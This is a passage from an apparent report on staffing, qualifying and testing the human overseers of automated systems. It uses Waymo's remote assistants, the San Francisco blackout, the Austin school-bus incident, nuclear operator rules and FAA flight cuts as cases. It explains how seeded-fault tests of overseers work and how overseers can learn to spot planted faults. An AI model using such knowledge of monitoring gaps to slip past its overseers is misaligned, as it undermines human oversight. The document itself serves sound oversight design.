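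*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a second paper on the same experiment, describes the method in more detail and gives reasons not to rely too heavily on the 1:5 or 1:7 ratios. Each trial lasted 15 minutes, which is too short to show much of a vigilance decrement. The participants were experienced drivers but had little practice at monitoring. The vehicles also gave them a good deal of information. When a vehicle requested help, participants sent it 92% of the time, and when it did not, they left it alone 94% of the time. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of how well people notice problems that a vehicle fails to report, and noticing those problems is the main reason to have somebody watching.

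The ratio also leaves out the people who answer the calls for help. Each vehicle ran into a situation designed to prompt a call about once every ten minutes, so seven vehicles would produce 42 calls an hour. If each call took three minutes, the calls would create 2.1 hours of work every hour, which would require at least three people besides the one watching. A real fleet would presumably need help less often, because the researchers made trouble frequent to keep participants engaged. Still, a company that cited the study to justify one employee for seven vehicles would be leaving out the staff who answer the calls.

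Aviation research points to a similar limit. In a study by NASA and the Florida Institute of Technology, reported in Aerospace America, people who supervised aircraft from the ground looked at mock-up displays for ten vehicles. The supervisors worried that their attention would suffer, and the researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new interface. The mock-ups were static, so the study recorded what operators expected but did not measure their performance.

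There is no fixed ratio of vehicles to overseers when the overseers only answer requests. The number of vehicles that keep one person busy is the average time between a vehicle's requests divided by the time it takes to handle one. If each vehicle needs help once an hour and each request takes ten minutes, that number is six. If each needs help once every 397 hours and each request takes five minutes, it is nearly 4,800. Both cases appear in Goodall's tables, and they differ only in how often a vehicle gets stuck and how hard it is to free.

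### Waymo's assistance desk

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, a ratio of about 1:43. That looks reckless next to a recommendation of 1:5. Waymo replies that its assistants only answer requests and do not watch the cars, so research on how many vehicles a person can monitor does not apply to them.

Waymo's argument against the comparison is sound, but it doesn't show that 70 people are enough. A team that answers requests should be judged by its workload and waiting times, and one person for every 43 cars could be ample or far too few, depending on how often the cars request help. Neither Waymo nor any of the other six companies that Senator Markey questioned has published that figure.

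Waymo's own numbers still imply some limits. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars give over 400,000 rides in that time, so assistants can spend an average of at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride, even if they never pause. The true average must be lower, because requests would keep piling up if assistants were always busy.

Driverless cars probably request help far more often than older data would suggest. Goodall had no figures on these requests, so he used the rate at which test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode, though he warned that this might understate the real rate. For Waymo in 2018, it was once every 397 hours. At that rate, with five minutes per request, 3,000 vehicles would take up 63% of one assistant's time, but Waymo has 70 assistants on duty. Part of the gap may be spare capacity, but it is more likely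 that driverless cars send many minor requests that test cars with a driver on board never had to send.

The 70 are also split among four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to Reuters, and only the US-based Event Response Team manages crashes. Waymo has not given the size of this team, which may run short of staff in an emergency whatever the overall ratio. Filling 70 posts at 5.25 people each would take nearly 370 people, so news reports that Waymo has 70 remote assistants in all are probably mistaking the number on duty for the number on the payroll.

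### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver should, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for an answer.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that signals began to fail at about noon and that for the first few hours its cars crossed the junctions without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose well above normal, assistants took longer to respond, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to their depots. *Autonomously navigating the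 real world*, which Waymo wrote soon after the blackout, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. It also describes over 1,500 robotaxis as stalled, which confuses stops with cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic or a slow merge. This is plausible because the whole city was in gridlock that evening, but the filing does not break the stops down by cause.

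*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the same evening from the city's side. Between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday.

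The city's records suggest that the trouble began earlier than Waymo's account implies. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car before other crews could get in. The hotline had already failed before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, when the city had also activated its Emergency Operations Center, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the line, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. An unprecedented power cut therefore does not fully explain the city's difficulty in reaching Waymo.

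Most of the reports to the city on 20 December came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A backlog of requests could explain this. The team of seven overseers described earlier can handle 84 requests an hour and normally receives 60. If requests triple to 180 for one hour, 96 are left waiting, and a car that joins the queue then waits 69 minutes. Once requests return to normal, the team can clear only 24 of the backlog an hour, so it needs another four hours to catch up. Waymo's own queue may have been shorter or longer, and the late peak may have other causes, including the time it took to get hundreds of cars off the streets. But a company that suspends service when its overseers are already overwhelmed should expect the effects to last well into the evening.

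Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Much of what Waymo has since disclosed supports him. Nearly an hour passed between the surge in the cars' requests for permission to cross junctions and the suspension of service. At a city hearing in March 2026, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager said the company's protocol was to get riders to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service. PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had also been too optimistic. According to SFCTA's summary of the hearing, Waymo also said that the surge had delayed its answers to the first responders' hotline.

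The number of assistants on duty that evening is unknown. The figure of 70 dates from two months later, and at the hearing Waymo declined to give its ratio of operators to vehicles or say when it would increase its capacity.

### Planning for the peak

Goodall had tested his model against a disaster, with reassuring results. His scenario was a sudden evacuation of a city that put an extra million automated vehicles on the road at the busiest hour. On the night shift, 57% of requests could not get an immediate answer, but the average wait was only eight seconds. However, the test kept each vehicle's request rate at its usual level, and the extra million vehicles added less than 6% to the night-time peak. In San Francisco, the surge came from existing cars sending requests far more often, all for the same reason. An organisation with a technically uniform fleet should expect this kind of surge.

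Emergencies strengthen the case for planning by peak demand because they put pressure on everyone at once. On 20 December the city's 911 operators received 3,978 calls, against a daily average of 2,785, and calls to the fire department, whose crews had to move stranded robotaxis, were 58% above average. SFMTA therefore wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and wants companies to test those plans in exercises with the city. Roy (2025), in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, reports that Koopman and another specialist, Missy Cummings, would add permit requirements above a certain fleet size, so that operators have to show they can cope with large-scale failures. Koopman said that an earthquake would have been worse.

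Keeping enough overseers on duty for the worst hour of the year is expensive. To handle 180 requests an hour with a wait as short as on a normal day, the desk in the example would need 18 overseers on duty instead of seven, which would mean employing 95 people instead of 37. On most days, more than two-thirds of those on duty would have nothing to do. Too little work can also hurt performance. Coventry's participants interfered too much when they had only three vehicles to watch, and overseers who rarely handle a case get little practice at it. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, asked for a less wasteful arrangement, a workforce that Waymo could enlarge quickly in an emergency. That works only if the additional people have trained for the task and can start within minutes.

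Waymo has put more of its effort into reducing the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there no longer need to ask an assistant before crossing a dark junction (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is the most effective way to shorten the queue, because the cars never make the requests, but it also removes a human check. The company says it introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days, and they may well have become redundant. Judging that would require knowing how often an assistant told a car to stay where it was, and Waymo's filing to the commission doesn't include that figure. The change would also do little for a surge with a different cause, such as an earthquake that left rubble in the road.

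Waymo's other new measure, an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, may be as useful. In the example, the backlog grows by 1.6 requests a minute once demand has tripled. If the organisation notices and returns requests to their normal rate after ten minutes, 16 are waiting and the seven overseers clear them in 40 minutes. If it takes an hour to act, clearing the backlog takes them four hours.

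## How do overseers qualify, and when must they qualify again?

An organisation has to decide who is fit to start work as an overseer, then keep checking that each overseer can still do the job. Of the seven driverless-vehicle companies that Senator Markey questioned, Waymo gave the fullest account of how it does both. Its steps are easiest to follow through the example of someone applying to become a remote assistant.

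### From application to live requests

Waymo requires applicants to have a driving licence and pass the background, drug, colour-vision and spatial checks it has published. According to Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, they must also have had a clean driving record for at least five years, and applicants in the Philippines need upper-intermediate English. After hiring, Waymo picks 45% of its assistants at random every three months and tests them for drugs and alcohol. If the draws are independent, about one assistant in eleven goes a year without a test.

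Waymo's training includes lectures on what the driving software can do. Trainees also watch experienced assistants, practise on replays of real events, and use the live tools under supervision before an instructor evaluates their work. Waymo sets a separate certification test for each type of request, so a new assistant might qualify to check whether a cabin is clean but not to suggest a path round an obstacle. The software sends each request only to an assistant certified for it, and assistants have no access to the system that enforces this.

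Certifying people for one type of request at a time lets them start on simple work and, in principle, lets someone who fails at one task carry on with the others. It also makes waits longer, as splitting any team into specialists does.

The other companies describe similar stages. Motional's training takes about 60 days. May Mobility scores trainees against a standard rubric and lets them assist real vehicles under supervision, first on private roads and then on public ones. At Tesla, a team lead evaluates each trainee after the course and again after a set of simulated cases, and the trainee needs a passing score. But no company gives its pass mark or the share of trainees who fail, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the tests are.

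Once an assistant starts answering live requests, Waymo measures how often the answers are correct and how long they take. In a monthly coaching session, a team lead uses a sample of the assistant's cases to find gaps in knowledge. Waymo says that it decertifies assistants immediately for mistakes and requires remedial training before they return to live work. It also requires all assistants to take "recertification training" every six months, but does not explain whether the training ends in a test they can fail.

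### The school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

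The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report gives no reason for the assistant's answer. The assistant may have misread the picture, pressed the wrong button or hurried. If most such prompts concern buses with their lights off, "No" would usually be right, and an assistant might start giving that answer out of habit, though this is conjecture. These explanations call for different remedies. A refresher course in Texas traffic law would probably have made no difference, because the question was about what the assistant could see, not what the law required.

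The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence. Waymo's overseas assistants need only a local licence, but this assistant was in Michigan and so very probably had a US one. The office also asks whether a slow connection had left the assistant with an outdated picture. Waymo gives the typical one-way delay for its US centres as 150 milliseconds. A delay that short matters little when a bus has stopped with its arms out, although the delay that morning may not have been typical. It is therefore unclear whether stricter selection would have prevented the error.

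Waymo guards against bad advice by letting the driving software reject it. In Austin, however, the software had requested a fact that it could not determine confidently itself, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Such requests give the assistant more influence over the car than the word "advice" suggests, so a deployer should presumably set a higher standard for certifying people to answer them.

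Under its own policy, Waymo should have decertified the assistant at once, but the NTSB does not report whether it did. Instant decertification can apply only to mistakes that somebody notices. In this case the school district reported the incident, and its buses carry cameras that record vehicles driving past the stop arms. If an assistant wrongly told a car that a lane was clear, there would usually be no such report or recording, and Waymo would learn of the error only if the case turned up in its sample or something went wrong.

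Better assistants would have solved only part of the problem in Austin. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen school-bus violations there by late January. The NTSB has described an assistant's part in only one of them. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that none of the events had involved a collision and that its cars did better around school buses than human drivers. The company had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, describes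 the query as a check on whether that recall worked.

### Planted faults

Seeded tests are a better way to find out who needs retraining than waiting for an outsider to report a mistake. The organisation plants known faults in the work and counts how many each overseer catches. Airports test baggage screeners this way with threat image projection, in which software adds fictitious threats to X-ray images and records how many the screener catches.

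Planting threat images among real bags measures how often screeners catch them under ordinary working conditions, such as when a queue is building and hours remain in the shift. An examination cannot measure this, because candidates know they are being tested. The catch rate has to be read alongside the false alarm rate, since a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%. The test also covers only threats that someone thought to include in the image library.

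Planting faults in an AI system's output takes more care than testing screeners with fictitious bombs, which harm nobody if missed. If a reviewer approves a planted bug, it could reach customers unless the deployer's software removes it first. A company could test remote assistants by sending a recorded event through the normal queue, with no real car waiting for the answer. Waymo already trains assistants with replays of recorded events, but in its letter it does not mention putting them among live requests.

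Planting faults to test an overseer distorts the result mainly by making faults more common. Suppose an overseer reviews 2,000 outputs a month, and two of them are faulty. If the deployer plants 20 more faulty outputs, the overseer sees 22 faults in 2,020 outputs, about eleven times the usual rate. People tend to catch a larger share of common targets than of rare ones, so an overseer who catches 70% of faults in that month may catch a smaller share in a month without planted faults.

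If a deployer plants faults all year round, the overseer's extra suspicion is part of normal work, and the catch rate fairly describes performance with the programme in place. Real faults are also more likely to be caught, provided that the planted ones look like them. The catch rate is misleading if the deployer tests for one month and quotes the result for the other eleven. Telling overseers about each hit or miss also makes them more suspicious, because it keeps reminding them that faults exist.

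### Fourteen out of twenty

Suppose our overseer catches 14 of 20 planted faults, or 70%, and the deployer expects 80%. Twenty is a small sample, and a good overseer can have a bad run. A 95% confidence interval shows how much room that leaves. Statisticians calculate it by a method that, over many repeated tests, would produce a range containing the true catch rate about 95% of the time. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed share p, the number of faults n, and z = 1.96:

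centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the centre is 0.668 and the half-width 0.187, so the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. That range is much too wide to justify dismissing the overseer, who may be missing half the faults or may be well above the standard.

A manager who uses a fixed cut-off faces the same problem. If the deployer removes anybody who catches 14 or fewer, an overseer whose true rate is 80%, exactly the standard, has about a 20% chance of being removed through bad luck. In the team of 37 needed to keep seven people on duty day and night, about seven would fail each round even if all 37 exactly met the standard. An overseer whose true rate is only 60% has about a one in eight chance of passing.

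A lower cut-off does not solve this problem. At 12 out of 20, the whole interval lies below 80%, which looks like firm evidence against one person. But if 37 people all meet the standard, about one per round will score 12 or lower by chance, so a manager who looks only at the worst result will regularly see a score that low.

Planting more faults narrows the interval. If the overseer catches 56 of 80, again 70%, the interval runs from 59% to 79%, just below the standard. But planting all 80 in one month would make faults about 39 times as common as they really are. Spreading them over four months avoids that, but the overseer's performance may change in that time. The deployer can also pool the whole team's results. Twenty faults for each of 37 people makes 740, and a team that catches 70% of them has an interval of roughly 67% to 73%. The deployer can therefore use seeded tests to detect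 that a team has fallen below standard well before it can identify which members have.

The faults given to different overseers also have to be equally hard. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed most of the defects in one task and hardly any in another. Two equally able overseers could therefore score 14 and 18 if they received different faults.

A deployer can still act on weak evidence such as a score of 14 if the action is easy to reverse, such as moving the overseer to simpler requests and planting more faults. Tesla temporarily takes an assistant off live work for coaching when an audit reveals a gap in knowledge. May Mobility turns a badly handled case into a training simulation and counsels the assistant who handled it. It dismisses people only if the problem is severe or persists after repeated attempts to correct it. Waymo's rule is quicker but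 also ends in remedial training rather than dismissal. The rule's main weakness is that any assistant who answers hundreds of requests a day will make some mistakes, however competent, and Waymo has not said which mistakes count.

### How reactor operators stay qualified

Nuclear power has the most complete scheme for keeping people qualified to oversee a largely automated system. The scheme does not concern AI, but it covers stages that the driverless-vehicle companies leave vague. The rules are in *Operators' Licenses* (1987), from the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its federal regulations. The details here are from the July 2026 text.

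A reactor operator needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Before taking the written examination and operating test, an applicant must have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, either at the plant or on a simulator that copies it. Anyone who fails can apply again after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one, and each time the employer must describe the extra training. The licence covers one plant and lasts six years, but it ends early if the operator leaves the company.

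eCFR's *Conditions of licenses* requires licensed operators to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to remain entitled to work. That is 56 or 60 hours, little more than a tenth of a full-time job, so the rule mainly affects people who have moved into management or been away. Operators who fall short must spend 40 hours on shift under a licensed colleague in the position they will return to, including a complete tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts. The plant then certifies that they are ready. This process is a check on lost practice and does not in itself require a new examination.

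Operators must requalify regularly, whether or not they have been away. Each requalification programme lasts no more than 24 months, and the next must follow promptly. The programme includes a comprehensive written examination, and operators also take an operating test every year. The standard programme contains a long list of exercises as well. Some rehearse events that most operators will probably never face at work, such as a loss of coolant, which they must practise every year but can do on a simulator. Others require operators to control equipment by hand, such as the water supply to the steam generators during startup. A plant can replace the list with a training programme based on an analysis of the job, if the NRC approves it.

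If an operator fails the requalification tests, the NRC may require more training, and proof that it was completed, before the operator returns to licensed duties. The plant normally runs these tests itself, but the NRC can run its own instead. The plant has to keep each operator's test papers and answers until the licence is renewed, so there would be a record if it set easy tests.

The NRC sets separate requirements for recent practice, tested skill and rare emergencies. That separation is a more useful lesson for AI deployers than the minimum of 56 hours a quarter, which is a judgement about reactors. The existence of these rules does not prove that they work, and nothing in them shows that 56 hours is the right minimum.

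US mammogram readers follow a similar scheme that counts cases instead of shifts. They must complete a minimum number of readings over 24 months, and a reader who falls short must do supervised readings before working alone again. Counting cases suits work that arrives one case at a time, because a person can work a whole quiet shift and get very little practice.

Even a count of the cases a remote assistant has handled could hide a lack of practice with rare types of request. If one request in 2,000 concerns a school bus and an assistant answers 100 requests a shift, the assistant has about a 78% chance of seeing no school bus in five shifts. If assistants are certified by type of request, as they are at Waymo, their recent practice should be recorded by type too. Practice with the rare types will have to come from simulation, much as it does for reactor operators preparing for a loss of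 coolant.

### What AI overseers have so far

Deployers have adopted some of these elements for AI overseers. Several driverless-vehicle companies test people before they start, check a sample of their work and retrain them after mistakes. Waymo repeats its recertification training every six months, while reactor operators take their operating test once a year. No other company's letter gives a fixed interval for retraining. Zoox also retrains its assistants when it updates their tools or extends the area where its cars drive. Retraining after such changes is sensible for any AI system, since a software update can immediately make an overseer's knowledge of the system's faults out of date.

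Qualification rules for people who oversee AI agents are mostly proposals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving overseers who miss one a break, a rotation to other work or retraining. They also suggest that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, so that they keep the expertise to judge its output. Their position paper does not test whether regular practice without AI keeps an overseer's miss rate down.

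| | US reactor operators | Waymo's remote assistants | Proposals by Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises | Federal regulator | Waymo | Deployer |
| Minimum recent work | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | None published | None |
| Routine checks | Operating test every year; written examination in each programme of up to 24 months | Sampled cases; recertification training every six months | Planted errors; audits of past decisions |
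| After a long absence | 40 supervised hours | None published | None |
| After failure | NRC may require more training, with proof | Instant decertification, then remedial training | Break, rotation or retraining |
| Practice without automation | Manual control exercises in the standard programme | None published | Regular unaided work |

The largest gaps are that none of the seven letters gives a minimum amount of recent work or explains what an assistant must do after three months away. The companies may have internal rules on this, since several withheld their procedures as confidential. No outside body licenses individual assistants. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) reported that it had found no federal standards for remote assistance and promised a bill that would set qualifications.

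Practice without AI requires more staff, which may explain why deployers have been slow to adopt it. If each overseer spent one working day in 20 on unaided work, the team of 37 would have to grow to 39 to cover the same seven posts. This increase is small, but the benefit is hard to demonstrate because the evidence that overseers lose their skills is limited. For remote assistants, it is also unclear what the unaided task would be. Driving a car is the obvious candidate, and Tesla includes it in its initial training, but a person can drive well without being good at judging a junction through a remote car's cameras.

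Mitchell and colleagues also point out the risks of measuring overseers so closely. An employer could use the data for performance reviews, and a measure tends to stop measuring what it used to once people have a stake in it. Reviewers who know that the software times them can leave a page open without reading it. Overseers who fear losing their posts over a missed plant may learn to recognise plants, or may stop anything even slightly doubtful. Stopping too much would raise the false alarm rate, which is another reason to track it, but an overseer who had learned to recognise plants would appear to be performing very well.

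### Knowledge and alertness

A common objection to licensing is that it tests knowledge, while many oversight failures involve people who know what to do. Candidates take the examination rested and expecting trouble, but six months later they may be working alone at four in the morning after weeks without a problem. Faas and colleagues, following Sterz and colleagues, likewise treat knowledge and freedom from fatigue as separate requirements.

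The objection is right about written examinations. It is weaker against operating tests, in which the candidate has to notice a problem and respond to it, and weaker still against planted faults, because the overseer doesn't know when one is coming. A planted fault can catch an overseer who is half asleep, but a miss doesn't show whether the cause was sleepiness or ignorance. A manager who responds to every miss with retraining will therefore sometimes retrain someone who was only tired.

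Nuclear regulators manage operator fatigue through rules separate from licensing. The rules in eCFR require at least ten hours off between work periods in most cases, a 34-hour break in any nine days and, for people on 8-hour shifts, an average of at least one day off a week. The NRC has proposed replacing the prescriptive requirements in its security and fitness-for-duty rules with performance-based ones, which could change how plants meet such limits. Rules on what operators can do would still be separate from rules on their condition at work.

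Some driverless-vehicle companies have an early version of the same arrangement. May Mobility's assistants answer a questionnaire before every shift about whether they are rested and sober, and a manager also assesses them. They take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes they work. Tesla uses software to detect inattention. A questionnaire relies on people to judge their own tiredness accurately, and employees may hesitate to admit they are tired even if the company promises not to punish them. These measures probably improve alertness more than any certificate could, but they would not have helped an alert assistant who had never learned to recognise a stop arm on camera.

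Knowledge and alertness may also be less separate than the objection implies. In the CCTV study by Donald and colleagues, only the specialists avoided a decline, perhaps because people who know what they are looking for find it easier to keep looking. The study compared different people, so it cannot prove that training caused the difference, but it gives some reason to think that building skill also helps attention. A deployer that can fund only one programme would learn most from planting faults, because overseers need both knowledge and alertness to catch them. It could then compare the misses by hour of shift and by type of fault to see whether its overseers need rest or training.

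## What can an organisation do while its overseers are below strength?

Hiring and training take too long to fix an immediate shortage of overseers. Motional, for example, needs about 60 days to train a remote assistant. Until new people are ready, an organisation can ask more of its current overseers, call in a reserve or give the team less to oversee.

The right choice depends on what the team lacks. A break restores a tired overseer's attention, but it leaves an understaffed team with one fewer person on duty.

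| Measure | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter spells and rotation | Fewer people at the desk at any moment | Good in laboratory watchkeeping, mixed in real work |
| Reserve staff | Pay and regular practice for people the desk rarely needs | Arithmetic supports it, unless everyone is absent for the same reason |
| Overtime | Fatigue | Fills posts, but nobody has measured the effect on AI oversight |
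| Second reviewer | Up to double the staff time | Strong on paper, no benefit in an experiment with students |
| Fewer systems in operation | Lost service | Reduces the workload directly |
| Low-risk tasks only | Loss of what may be the most useful work | Plausible, but untested for AI oversight |
| Safe state | The whole service, and any harm from stopping | Prevents new faults, if the system can stop safely |

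### Rest, reserves and overtime

May Mobility's pattern of a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work would require almost eight people on duty to keep seven seats occupied. With seven people, an average of about 6.2 seats would be occupied. Rotation loses less working time if overseers alternate between live requests and work that can wait, such as auditing last week's cases, because somebody has to do the audits anyway.

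Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation and dividing long, high-stakes tasks among several people. They point out that a scheduled break does not depend on the overseer's judgement at the time, so people too tired to notice their own tiredness still get one. That is a good reason to schedule breaks, though the researchers have not tested how much such breaks improve the oversight of AI agents.

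A small reserve can cover ordinary absences. If each of seven overseers has an independent 5% chance of missing a shift, at least one will be absent from about 30% of shifts, but two or more from only about 4%. One qualified person on call would therefore usually be enough. This calculation fails when people are absent for the same reason, such as flu, snow or unpaid wages, which is when the organisation most needs its reserve.

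Overtime is usually the quickest measure to arrange. Suppose five of the 37 people who staff the seven posts fall ill. The other 32 can fill every shift by working about 16% longer. But seven tired overseers can be slower than six rested ones. In the earlier example, the average wait was 3.7 minutes with the tired team and 2.9 minutes with the rested one. If fatigue slows the full team by more than about 17%, leaving one post empty gives a shorter wait. It is not known whether overtime slows people who oversee AI that much, and the comparison ignores any extra faults that tired overseers miss.

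US nuclear plants must limit overtime. *Work hours* (eCFR, July 2026 text) caps work for people in safety-related jobs at 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. Plants must also either provide a minimum number of days off or keep each person's average to 54 hours a week over periods of up to six weeks. They can relax the rules on days off and the weekly average during the first 60 days of an outage, when a reactor is shut down and there is a lot of work to do.

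A plant can waive the limits for an individual, but not just because it is short of people. According to eCFR's *Waivers and exceptions*, a manager must decide that the extra work is necessary to prevent or reduce a safety problem, or to keep the site secure. A trained supervisor must then assess the person face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work begins. The assessment must consider at least the person's work over the past 14 days and the time of day, and the plant must record its reasons for the waiver.

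Every year the plant must also review the hours people worked and the waivers it granted, to judge whether it has enough staff. An AI deployer could easily copy this review. Overtime in most weeks of the year means that the team is too small, while a single week of it may only mean that several people had flu.

The legal limits on working hours are a poor guide to team size. At 54 hours a week, 22 people could cover the seven posts that normally take 37, but only if nobody was ever ill, on leave, in training or on a break. A deployer that normally scheduled its staff for the legal maximum would have no extra hours to use in an emergency.

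### A second reviewer

If overseers miss too many faults, an organisation might have two people check each output. Suppose each misses 30% of faults and their misses are independent. Both then miss only 30% of 30%, or 9%. But a reviewer who can see a colleague's decision may simply agree with it. If that happens half the time, the pair misses 30% of faults in those cases and 9% in the others:

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 9% = 19.5%

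The extra reviewer is then worth half as much. An organisation can reduce copying by hiding the earlier decision, but the two reviewers may still miss the same faults because some faults are hard for everybody. If each reviewer misses 10% of the easy half of the faults and 50% of the hard half, each still misses 30% overall. When they work separately, 1% of the easy faults and 25% of the hard ones get past both reviewers, or 13% of all faults.

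In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, one overseer caught 7 of 10 faults and wrongly stopped 50 sound outputs. A colleague would have to check the 943 outputs that the overseer let through. Working independently and equally well, the colleague would catch about two more faults and wrongly stop about 47 more sound outputs. The extra checking and wrongly stopped outputs may be justified if a missed fault could kill somebody, but hardly if it would only leave a spelling mistake on an invoice.

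A team that is short of people rarely has the capacity to check everything twice. If the seven overseers at the request desk did so, their offered load would rise from five to ten and the queue would grow without limit. Double-checking one request in five would raise the load to six and the average wait for each check from 0.8 minutes to about three.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) tested whether pairs resist a computer's mistakes better than individuals do. In the experiment, 144 students used a simple flight simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. They followed a moving target with a joystick and watched gauges and a map, while an automated aid told them when to press a button. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*,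 a report to NASA.

Individuals and pairs missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If partners had noticed events independently of each other, pairs would have missed about 1.1 events and individuals about 2.6. An experiment of this size should have detected a gap that wide, but it could have failed to detect a smaller benefit from working in pairs.

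People may try less hard when they share responsibility. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The flight experiment also made it hard for the second person to help, because they had to work through 75 multiplication problems while watching and could not press the buttons. A reviewer who checks each case separately, with nothing else to do, might help more.

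Training worked better than a partner, at least against wrong instructions. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. No measure reduced the number of unannounced events they missed. An organisation that is short of people could give this sort of briefing, but it would still need another way to find faults that its automated monitor does not flag.

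### Minimum crews

Overtime limits protect individuals, but they do not guarantee that anyone is on duty. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the NRC published a rule in 1983 requiring a minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators on every shift.

A plant with a full roster can still fall below its minimum staffing. NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes a lapse at the Byron plant on 14 October 1993, when one reactor was at full power and the other was shut down. The senior operator in charge of the shared control room left for a routine tour, and a foreman with the same kind of licence took over but then left to look into an equipment problem. For about 22 minutes the room had no senior operator, and the other operators did not realise until a colleague called and asked for one. Byron had enough qualified people on site, so hiring more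 would not obviously have prevented the lapse. A rule that nobody leaves until a named replacement is in the seat would have been more useful.

A fixed minimum can also discourage a plant from working out how many staff it needs. According to NRC's *Issue 175*, researchers found that plants did not set their staffing levels systematically, although methods for doing so existed. At every plant in the survey, the technical specifications required the same number of licensed operators as the federal minimum.

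Newer federal rules, as they appear in eCFR, cover plants that depend on operators to limit an accident. An applicant must instead use an analysis of the work to explain why its proposed crew is large enough, and the plant must then follow the staffing plan the regulator approves. This approach seems more suitable for AI systems than a single staffing number, because AI systems differ far more from one another than reactors do.

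### Flight cuts at 40 US airports

Air traffic control offers the clearest recent case of an authority reducing activity to match what its staff could handle. The case does not involve AI, but controllers are like any overseers whose workload depends on how much work someone else schedules.

When the US government shut down on 1 October 2025 after its funding lapsed, air traffic controllers had to work without pay. More of them began to miss work, citing stress and the need for second jobs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, said that delays were growing, that unpredictable staff shortages were causing fatigue, and that its safety data showed increasing stress, particularly at 40 busy airports. Its *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025), which took effect on 7 November, required airlines to cut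 their domestic flights at those airports between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., in four steps.

| From | Planned cut | Cut in force |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 4% | 4% |
| 11 November | 6% | 6% |
| 13 November | 8% | 6% |
| 14 November | 10% | 6% |
| 15 November | 10% | 3% |
| 17 November | 10% | None |

The order also limited commercial space launches to nighttime. Controllers at short-staffed facilities could drop optional work without waiting for the next step in the airline cuts. They could stop handling practice approaches and parachute flights, and stop giving radar help to pilots flying by sight.

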